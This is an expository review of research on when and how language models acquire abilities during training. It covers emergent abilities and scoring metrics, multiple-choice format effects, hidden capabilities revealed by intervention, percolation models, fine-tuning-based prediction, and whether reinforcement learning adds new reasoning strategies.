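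A model that never learns the earlier skill should be worse at the later one if the later skill builds on it, but not if the order only reflects difficulty. Şahin and colleagues trained a model to copy less, and it still learned from examples about as well as an ordinary model. This favours the difficulty explanation for this one pair of skills, although the model still did some copying.

The training history of individual attention heads gives some support to the other side. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that induction heads appeared in the Pythia models around step 1,000 and heads that carry function vectors around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Learning to copy may have helped these heads develop their later function. Another possibility is that they came to do both jobs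 at once, which lowered their measured copying score. The researchers suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

### Frequency and the quanta hypothesis

The order could also come from how often training text calls for each skill. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn in indivisible units, called quanta, each of which is a fact or skill that a model either has or lacks. In this quanta hypothesis, models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

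frequency of the kth quantum ∝ 1/k^(α + 1)

If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, then with α = 0.4 the tenth quantum takes 10^1.4 ≈ 25 times as long to learn as the first. After a model has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to n^(−α), so the loss curve is smooth even though the model learns each quantum abruptly.

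Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity problems, each of which depends on three bits out of 100, with frequencies that followed this law. The loss on each problem stayed level and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Across Pythia language models of different sizes, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of one. Either most predictions draw on many quanta, or learning isn't made of discrete units. The researchers call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption.

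Frequency explains a shared order if each skill is needed about as often in one collection of text as in another. It can also explain why composite tasks come late. Text that requires the name of a capital city in uppercase is rarer than text that just requires the name, so the model would learn the composite second even if it learned the two tasks separately. But the simplest form of the hypothesis cannot easily explain success on combinations that hardly occur in text. Few documents contain a French word followed by its English translation in uppercase, yet OLMo-2 7B learned to produce such translations, presumably by reusing skills it had learned elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they treated quanta as independent and that a network of dependencies might describe them better.

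Other theories assume some dependence between skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several, including a "domino" account, in which learning of one skill speeds up sharply once another is fully learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this account's predictions about loss with those of the quanta model. When skill frequencies fall steeply, the quanta model predicts that loss improves faster with model size than with training time, with a larger power-law exponent for size. The domino model predicts equal exponents, which seems closer to published results, but neither model gives realistic exponents in every case.

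Frequency alone does not set the timing, since two models with the same architecture can learn tasks at different times from the same text. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of identical text. One model had first seen about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic proofs. It reached an average of 80% on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks 36 billion tokens earlier than a model that started from random weights, and at the end of training it scored 87.4%, compared with 77.3%. The two models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, differed by only 1%, and their BLiMP scores were also close, so neither measure would have revealed the gap.

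The figure of 36 billion tokens is uncertain, because the ordinary model must have passed 80% and then fallen back to finish at 77.3%. Each condition also had only one full run. Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of the models with some symbolic pretraining reached 80% on it, which excluded any task that only the ordinary model learned. Even so, a model that had first practised algorithms such as sorting finished at 76.8%, slightly below the ordinary one, so symbolic pretraining is not enough by itself to raise the score.

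## Multiple-choice tests and the dispute over emergent abilities

Developers usually follow a training run by testing its checkpoints on the same benchmark. A common choice is MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects such as history, law and mathematics, on which guessing scores 25%. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports tracking MMLU because it measures knowledge and reasoning that perplexity does not directly capture. *ZGCM-1* (2026) gives results for 54 checkpoints of another model. The model's accuracy on 1,425 MMLU questions averaged 26% over the first five checkpoints, 48% around 1 trillion training tokens, 57% around 2.5 trillion and 60% over the last five checkpoints, which end at 4.2 trillion.

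A model that scores 26% on MMLU may know very little, or it may know many of the answers but be unable to identify them by letter. This model therefore may not have learned most of what MMLU tests in its first trillion tokens, even though its scores suggest it did. The rule that turns a model's predictions into a score also affects when an ability seems to appear. Researchers have argued about both problems in a long dispute over "emergent abilities".

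### Jumps between model sizes

"Emergence" can refer to a jump in either of two kinds of graph. One shows a single model's performance during training, as the ZGCM-1 curve does. The other compares finished models of different sizes, so each point comes from a separate training run. A jump in the second kind is weak evidence of a jump in the first. If a small model finishes at 25% and one ten times larger finishes at 60%, the larger model's score may still have risen slowly over trillions of tokens.

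The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In the paper's graphs, scores stay near the guessing rate up to some size and then rise well above it. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models from three families with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

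Such jumps also surprised the models' developers. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test without the changes they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues thought better training data could lower these sizes. They also raised the main objection to their own claim, which is that strict scoring might explain the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores had not changed. They thought strict scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose between options.

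### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric usually creates the jump. Suppose an answer has several tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

exact-match accuracy = (accuracy per token)^(number of tokens)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

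| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 82% |

As accuracy per token rises from 80% to 90% to 98%, exact match rises from 11% to 35% to 82%. A model that gets half of the tokens right, as in the first row, would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether.

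Long answers can delay an emergence point within a single training run, just as extra steps do in composite tasks. A task with ten-token answers passes a 50% criterion only once per-token accuracy reaches 93%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. The formula assumes that errors on neighbouring tokens are independent. The researchers acknowledge that they are not, but accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

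"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the BIG-Bench results that earlier researchers had labelled emergent and found that more than 92% of them used either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy as the metric. This figure would mean more if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those metrics.

The argument is weaker for multiple-choice questions than for long answers. A multiple-choice question counts as right once the correct option becomes the most probable one, so a tiny change in probability can flip a single answer. But questions differ in difficulty, so they should flip at different model sizes, and the average score should then rise gradually. The average can jump only if many questions flip together. One possible cause is learning to answer by letter, which every question requires.

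Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

### A turning point in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, studied emergent abilities at checkpoints during training rather than in finished models. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They then plotted test scores against the training loss at each checkpoint, ignoring model size.

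The points from all three models fell on the same curve. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese examination, and a set of mathematical word problems in two languages, scores stayed at the guessing level until the loss reached about 2.2. If improvement on these tests depends on reaching a certain loss, a jump between model sizes is easy to explain, because with the same amount of data, only models above a certain size get below 2.2.

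The researchers then replaced accuracy on the two examinations with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also began to rise only at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in the LaMDA models, began to improve earlier. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. But it can improve without any gain in discrimination:

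| Model's answer to every question | Brier score if A is correct | Brier score if A is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on A | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 25% on each option | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Neither model distinguishes right options from wrong ones. The second has a better Brier score only because it has no bias towards A. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold, so the earlier improvement did not reflect any ability to answer the questions. Part of the smooth improvement in the LaMDA models could have the same cause.

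These results support a definite starting point but not a sudden jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. That threshold applies only to these models, since loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it. Models with equal losses can also score differently if their training data differed. Cheng and colleagues' two models, one of which was first trained on formal proofs, differed by 1% in perplexity but by ten points on simple tasks.

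### Clusters of training runs

Most graphs in this dispute show one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues did many runs per size, and their results, revised in February 2026, don't completely fit either side's account. In their experiment on adding long numbers, the 200 runs split into successes and failures at many model sizes.

Suppose, for example, that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 0%, and that the share of successes rises from 30% to 45% to 60% over three model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 27% to 41% to 54%, but the most common score stays at 0% for the first two sizes and jumps to 90% at the third. With only one run per size, the curve may jump at any of these sizes, or rise and then fall. Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave nearly straight curves over model size and others gave curves that jumped, although all the runs used the same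 data and settings.

The split itself appeared abruptly, once the models had at least two attention heads per layer or three layers. The researchers interpret this as the minimum size for learning the method. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so the size at which a single run first succeeds can greatly overstate how large a model has to be. (Baherwani and colleagues extended this idea from model size to timing within a run.)

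The two groups also appeared in the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token, so exact-match scoring did not create them. The gap between two models on this measure is never larger than their largest gap on a single token, so the measure cannot turn a small difference into a large one.

On a counting task, adding attention heads lowered the average accuracy of 250 runs over a range of sizes. Fewer runs succeeded as heads were added, although the successful ones kept getting better. A developer who trained only one model of each size might have concluded that larger models are worse at counting.

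In a third experiment, small models had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so the question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" starts with "does". A model that moves the first auxiliary instead starts with "doesn't". Every question in the training data fit both rules. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, models with three layers scored about 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore come from models that all apply the rules inconsistently, or from a mix of models that each follow one rule perfectly.

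### The answer format and the right option

Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues began with finished Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output matrix with random weights, different for each of 80 copies, and then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. (An appendix gives 20 copies per mixture for the larger model.)

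| Parameters | Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | MMLU accuracy of the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around or above 25% |

A score near 0% is far worse than guessing. A model that picked letters at random would be right a quarter of the time, so the low group must have been failing to give a letter at all. MMLU accuracy in this experiment therefore depends on two discriminations. The model has to recognise that the prompt calls for one of four letters, unlike ordinary text, and it has to tell the right option from the wrong ones:

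probability of the right letter = probability of giving any of the four letters × probability that the letter is right, if it gives one

Three imaginary models show how the two parts combine:

| | Gives one of the four letters | Letter is right, if given | Score when any output is allowed | Score when only the four letters count | Loss on the right letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format, no knowledge | 1% | 25% | 0.25% | 25% | 6.0 |
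| Format only | 96% | 25% | 24% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Format and knowledge | 96% | 75% | 72% | 75% | 0.3 |

The first two models are equally poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their scores differ by 24 points when they can output anything, but are the same when the test compares only the four answer letters. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about when improvement began just because they use different versions of the test.

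The clusters persisted when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. In the 10% condition, a statistical test for more than one peak gave p < 0.001, and in some other conditions clusters were visible in the loss but not in the accuracy. The loss on ordinary training text formed a single peak across the 80 copies, so the clusters were specific to MMLU. This is strong evidence that scoring answers as right or wrong did not create the gap. But the loss also falls sharply when a model learns the format, as the last column of the table shows, so the gap may have little to do with knowledge of history or law. The copies also shared all their other layers, which had already learned the format, and relearning it may be more all-or-nothing than learning it for the first time.

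The letter a model gives must also match the model's answer. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this skill symbol binding and reports that it varies greatly between models. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) devised a test that requires almost nothing else. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers four colours labelled A to D. All the models they tested could name the colour when allowed to write it out, so any failure on the lettered version came from the format. The researchers put the correct colour in each position in turn, so a model that always chooses A scores only 25%. Several models did almost perfectly on this test and much worse on MMLU, so the format could not explain most of their MMLU errors. The researchers also used the test to narrow down when an earlier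 Olmo model with 7 billion parameters had learned the format.

Choosing an option and naming its letter are separate steps inside the model too. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on two finished models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Right after the last option, a probe could read the winning option's position from the hidden states, but the letter became readable only near the point where the model answers. When they shuffled the letters and left the options in place, the early probe still found the winning position but failed to predict the new letter. Altering the models' activity along the probes' directions gave further evidence that the steps are separate.

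A test can avoid letters by using cloze scoring, which computes the probability of each option's full text after the question and picks the most probable option. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares this method with lettered questions. Cloze scoring requires no symbol binding, but it introduces another confound because common phrases are more probable than rare ones after almost any question. In the 2022 experiments, a model that was good at symbol binding generally did much better with letters than with cloze scoring.

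Learning the format probably doesn't fully explain the turning point that Du and colleagues found. Scores on RACE, another of their tests, improved from the start, even though it also consists of multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt. The mathematical word problems have no answer options, yet scores on them reached a turning point at about the same loss as scores on MMLU. Du and colleagues suggest that the tests on which scores improved late are harder.

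### One fact in six formats

A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may be unable to use the same fact elsewhere. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. It tested each fact in six formats, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing among four options and judging a statement true or false. A fact counted as learned in a format when the model's probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, averaged more than 0.6 over ten wordings.

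If a model stored each fact in one place and every format drew on it, a fact the model could use in one format should be available in any other format it had mastered. The researchers checked this for 1,031 combinations of fact and format, and in 48% of them the fact was not available in the second format. The figure was 50% for a model with 32 billion parameters. Some of these failures may still come from difficulty with the format, because the researchers considered a format mastered once the model could use it for a quarter of the facts.

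With true-or-false judgements excluded, facts that the model first showed by choosing from options carried over to another format on time in 3 to 42% of cases, depending on the formats. For facts that it first produced in its own words, the range was 40 to 90%. Picking an answer from a list takes less knowledge than producing it, so a multiple-choice test can give an earlier date for when a model learned a fact than other tests would.

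Elhelo and colleagues also looked for a cause inside finished models. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons that the model needed only for that combination. In one OLMo 2 model, disabling such a set lowered accuracy on the target combination by 29 to 89%, while accuracy on other facts and formats fell by at most 8%. Because the search favored such specific sets, the result shows that they exist but not how much of a typical fact's storage is separate.

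### Benchmarks and the study of training

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to use benchmarks. They take little compute, since a multiple-choice question needs only one token of output. Researchers can compare models by putting the same questions to any of them, including one whose weights are secret. Exact match can also be closer to what users need than a smoother metric. Counting wrong digits is a better way to follow a model's progress in arithmetic, but someone who adds up an invoice needs the whole total to be right.

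*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman et al., 2026) acknowledges the success of this approach but objects that improving scores on particular benchmarks gives little warning of failures and limited guidance about the next, larger model. It argues for studying training instead of finished models, and sets three goals of increasing difficulty: predicting a property of a model before its training ends, changing the course of a training run that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the desired properties. Developers can already predict the loss fairly accurately from a model's size and computing budget. The paper calls for the same success with capabilities, biases and safety.

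The dispute over emergent abilities supports part of this case. Graphs of finished models could not show whether a jump came from the metric, the seed or the answer format, and researchers made progress by examining checkpoints, repeating runs and looking inside the models. They still needed test scores at every stage, if only to define what they were trying to explain, so studying training does not replace benchmarks. Most of its promised benefits for capabilities have yet to be realized. Biderman and colleagues also warn that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what causes it.

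### Predicting scores from internal activity

Tests that require long written answers are slow, so Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tried to estimate a checkpoint's scores without having it write anything. They had a checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B answer each training question eight times and recorded how often it succeeded. They then trained a probe, a small transformer, to predict this success rate from the hidden states at every layer of the model as it read the question.

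On new questions from six benchmarks, the probe separated those the model usually got right from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.79. Predictions from the model's loss and simpler linear probes both reached only 0.58, barely better than guessing. The probe did worst on MMLU, at 0.67. Once the answers had been collected and the probe trained, evaluating a checkpoint took about 3 minutes instead of 47.

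A probe trained at step 200,000 also worked on later checkpoints, and still had an AUROC of 0.75 at the end of pretraining, well over a million steps later. The researchers conclude that the relation between hidden states and success hardly changes during training. A simpler explanation may be that the probe learned to recognise hard questions. Hard questions tend to stay hard, so such a probe would rank questions well at every checkpoint, even if it detected nothing about the model's progress. Comparing the probe with a predictor given only the text of each question would show how much of the result this explains.

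AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked, but a learning curve requires the average score. In one test, the researchers damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. The real average score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's predicted score fell only from 52% to 46%, less than a third of the real drop. If the probe underestimates gains in the same way, it would flatten the curve just where a new capability appears.

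## Abilities that ordinary prompts do not yet reveal

A low benchmark score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the prompt did not bring it out. For example, language models did badly on several BIG-Bench tasks but did much better when researchers had them reason step by step before answering. Elicitation is the search for conditions under which a model shows what it can do. It may involve a better prompt, a change to the model's internal activity or further training, and each raises the question of whether the model already had the ability.

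### Small blue circles

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images, to draw coloured circles. Each prompt was a few numbers giving the circle's colour and size. The training set contained 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle on request, a model has to treat colour and size as separate properties.

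The researchers plotted training in what they call concept space, a graph with one axis for each property. A separate classifier judged the colour and size of the generated images, so every checkpoint became a point and every training run a path:

| Images produced | Colour axis | Size axis |
|---|---|---|
| Large red circles | 0 | 0 |
| Large blue circles | 1 | 0 |
| Small red circles | 0 | 1 |
| Small blue circles (withheld from training) | 1 | 1 |

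The order in which the models learned properties depended on each property's concept signal, which is how much the image changes when the property changes. Park and colleagues varied the signal by changing how different red and blue were, or how different the two sizes were. The stronger a property's signal, the fewer steps the models needed to get that property right in 80% of the images for the withheld prompt. Strength had a similar effect in the deep linear network, which first learned the components that accounted for most of the data.

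The signals also determined the models' early mistakes. When prompted for a small blue circle, a model with a strong colour signal first drew large blue circles, and a model with a strong size signal first drew small red ones. Both had matched the unfamiliar prompt to a neighbouring class from training. Later the path turned sharply towards the correct corner, but neither the loss curve nor the accuracy curve showed this turn.

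Park and colleagues then tried to get small blue circles out of earlier checkpoints in two ways. One was to ask for a more intense blue than any in training. If the usual blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), as amounts of red, green and blue light, they went up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The other was to alter the vector h that the network computes from the prompt:

new h = h + α × blue component − β × large component

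Both methods consistently produced small blue circles from about step 6,000, close to the turn. Ordinary prompts worked only from about step 8,000, and only in some of the five runs.

These figures come from a search in which the researchers tried five colours and four values each of α and β, and for the colours they reported the best accuracy. Choosing a setting this way requires already knowing what the image should look like. But no setting worked on much earlier checkpoints, so the interventions depended on something the network had learned by step 6,000.

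It is less certain that the network learned it suddenly. Suppose the blueness of a small circle equals the blueness of the prompt multiplied by a sensitivity that grows steadily during training. The usual blue contains 0.2 more blue than red light and the most intense one 0.9 more, so the intense prompt would need only 22% of the sensitivity to produce the same blueness. It would therefore succeed earlier even without an abrupt change. Park and colleagues note that different methods began to work at about the same time in every run, which fits an abrupt change better. Separate curves for each setting would test this more directly, because stronger settings should succeed earlier if sensitivity grows steadily.

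In another experiment, the researchers took the part of the network that processes the prompt from the final checkpoint and inserted it into earlier ones. In some runs, small blue circles then appeared at about the same time as with the other methods. In those runs the rest of the network could apparently draw them already, and the processing of the prompt lagged behind. (In the Pythia models, part of the delay in choosing between "is" and "are" lay at the other end, in the readout.)

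Incomplete prompts lengthened the delay. When half of the prompts for red triangles left out the colour, ordinary requests for blue triangles still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while requests for a more intense blue succeeded after about 1,000. When all of the prompts for red triangles left out the colour, the model drew red triangles even when asked for blue, because nothing in training separated "triangle" from "red". In a test on photographs of celebrities, the model never produced women with hats from ordinary prompts in 2 million steps, but interventions produced them from about step 500,000.

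### Emergence as percolation

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) tried to define such turning points. They call a capability emergent if performance on a task that requires it improves discontinuously, several tasks improve this way at once, and the improvement coincides with the model learning some general regularity in the data. This is stricter than Wei and colleagues' definition, which required only that larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack.

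Researchers trained transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". Both were divided into ten classes, and an entity could occur only with properties of its own class. The models learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At about step 1,000 they suddenly learned which verbs could connect which subjects and objects, and shortly afterwards they improved at two narrower tasks, unscrambling sentences and building sentences from given words. Testing only those two tasks would have missed the earlier change that made the improvement possible.

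Matching entities with descriptive properties took longer. Accuracy at first stayed just above 10%, the guessing rate for ten classes, and then began to climb. The researchers estimated that a model that had only memorized the pairs it had seen could reach at most 20%. Their model reached 30 to 35%, so it must have inferred some pairs.

Percolation theory, which studies how connections spread through a network, suggests how. Draw a line between an entity and a property whenever they occur in the same sentence. Sentences about a tall man, a stoic man and a tall lawyer link "lawyer" to "stoic" by way of "tall" and "man", although no sentence mentions a stoic lawyer. With few lines, the graph consists of many small islands. Beyond a threshold, one island starts to absorb a large share of the others:

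number of lines at the threshold ≈ √(entities × properties)

For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 of the 16.2 million possible lines. If a model treats connected items as belonging together, its accuracy on unseen pairs should start to grow at this threshold. With the number of entities fixed, four times as many properties should make the growth start twice as late.

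Lubana and colleagues found this square-root pattern when they tested whether the models matched entities with suitable descriptive properties. The point at which the models began to unscramble descriptive sentences instead grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties meant an eightfold delay. The researchers do not explain this difference. The theory therefore more accurately predicted when the models would learn the regularity than when they would apply it to a harder task. It also predicts only how the timing changes with the number of properties, because it does not specify how many sentences a model needs to learn one pair. And in the theory the largest island grows continuously from the threshold, which would produce a bend in the learning curve rather than the jump that the definition of emergence requires.

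### Fine-tuning as an early warning

For large language models, nobody can list the regularities in the data and calculate a threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a more practical warning sign. Fine-tuning is brief further training on examples of a task. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU and three other tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With ordinary prompts, scores stayed near the guessing level until the pretraining loss fell below some value E. Fine-tuning moved E to a higher loss, which weaker models could reach, and more examples moved it further. They described this with two formulas:

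score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and A, B, C, k and α are fitted to the results. The prediction for a model without fine-tuning sets D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt, which is usually only a few. For example, if k were 0.05, α 1 and C 1.7, improvement would start at a loss of 2.13 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and at 1.78 with five examples in the prompt.

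The researchers fitted the formulas to only the smallest model, which scored at or near chance on all four tests without fine-tuning. The predicted values of E were within 0.1 of those found with the larger models. They also left out later checkpoints to measure how early they could make the prediction. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much computing power as the last model needed for the prediction. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K and about 2 on the other two tests. For a hard programming test, they predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to improve at around 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this.

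On MMLU, part of the shift could come from learning to answer by letter, which models pick up quickly during fine-tuning. The method also treats models with equal loss as interchangeable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a later study of how to predict the results of further training, warns against treating pretrained models with similar accuracy this way, because they can respond very differently to further training depending on which component skills they have and whether they can combine them.

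Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning uncovers an existing ability or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have produced. Much research since then has examined a closely related question about reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

To improve a language model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, developers typically have it write several solutions to each problem. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. The model before this stage is the base model. A widely used method, GRPO, gives each solution an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

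advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one solution out of eight is correct. The correct solution has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore build only on solutions the model sometimes finds, so it might only make those solutions more frequent.

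To find out what a base model can already solve, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, a single attempt will probably fail, but 256 attempts include at least one success 92% of the time, since 0.99^256 ≈ 0.08. A model can therefore improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256, as in this imaginary test with two problems:

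| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

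Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. Answers on AIME, one of the mathematics competitions Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME (leaving out one unclear case). The programming problems showed the same pattern, and a faulty program rarely passes all its tests by chance. The base models' lead at large k is therefore probably real.

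There is less evidence for the paper's stronger claim, that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers checked this on only two problems. They also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the pass@k curve at every k, so the small models could still improve.

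*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports part of their account. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Its single sampled attempts were right 23.5% of the time, so it could already solve most of these problems occasionally. Much of the benefit of short training came from a more consistent answer format, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

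### Evidence for new strategies

If the base model already solves nearly every problem within 256 attempts, pass@256 has little room to rise. Researchers who think reinforcement learning can add abilities have therefore designed tasks that the base model practically never solves. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that had learned individual operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning taught it to apply two operations in combinations it had not seen, and the skill extended to chains longer than those in training. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect. But Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that this experiment cannot rule out that pretraining had already taught the model to combine operations.

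Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial system of rewriting rules. If the rules replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Pretraining contained only single steps like these. In the main task, the model had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, a solution written one step at a time exceeded that limit, so the model needed shortcuts such as going from "bae" straight to "a".

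On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on easier levels, it solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each step. The model first improved at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Training on the model's own successful solutions worked less well because it also reinforced any invalid steps in them. GRPO also learns from failures, so it tends to suppress steps that occur more often in wrong solutions than in right ones.

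The results also held for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. After learning to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, it rarely solved problems that exceeded the token limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 such problems within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. In 7 of 9 cases, it correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

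These problems were hard partly because of the token limit. With more tokens, the base models might have solved some of them slowly, so the new ability may be to compress a familiar procedure. That is still more than choosing among complete solutions the model already produces. The ability also depended on pretraining, since reinforcement learning produced few shortcuts when the pretraining data contained the same share of simplifying steps but fewer of them in a row.

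Experiments on combining skills have given mixed results:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required two of these skills together.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved performance on chained problems only if the model had first trained on some two-part examples, and notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.
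- In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy on chains of four string operations below 3%. After supervised training had raised it to about 40%, reinforcement learning brought it to 50%.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on sets of three. Accuracy was 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems.

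The formula for the advantage explains much of this variation. A model that almost never completes a chain of four operations gets almost no signal from its attempts, while one that succeeds 40% of the time gets a signal from nearly every group of attempts. The formula cannot explain the failures in *OMEGA*. *OMEGA* deliberately left combined problems out of the training, so training did not reward the models for learning to combine skills.

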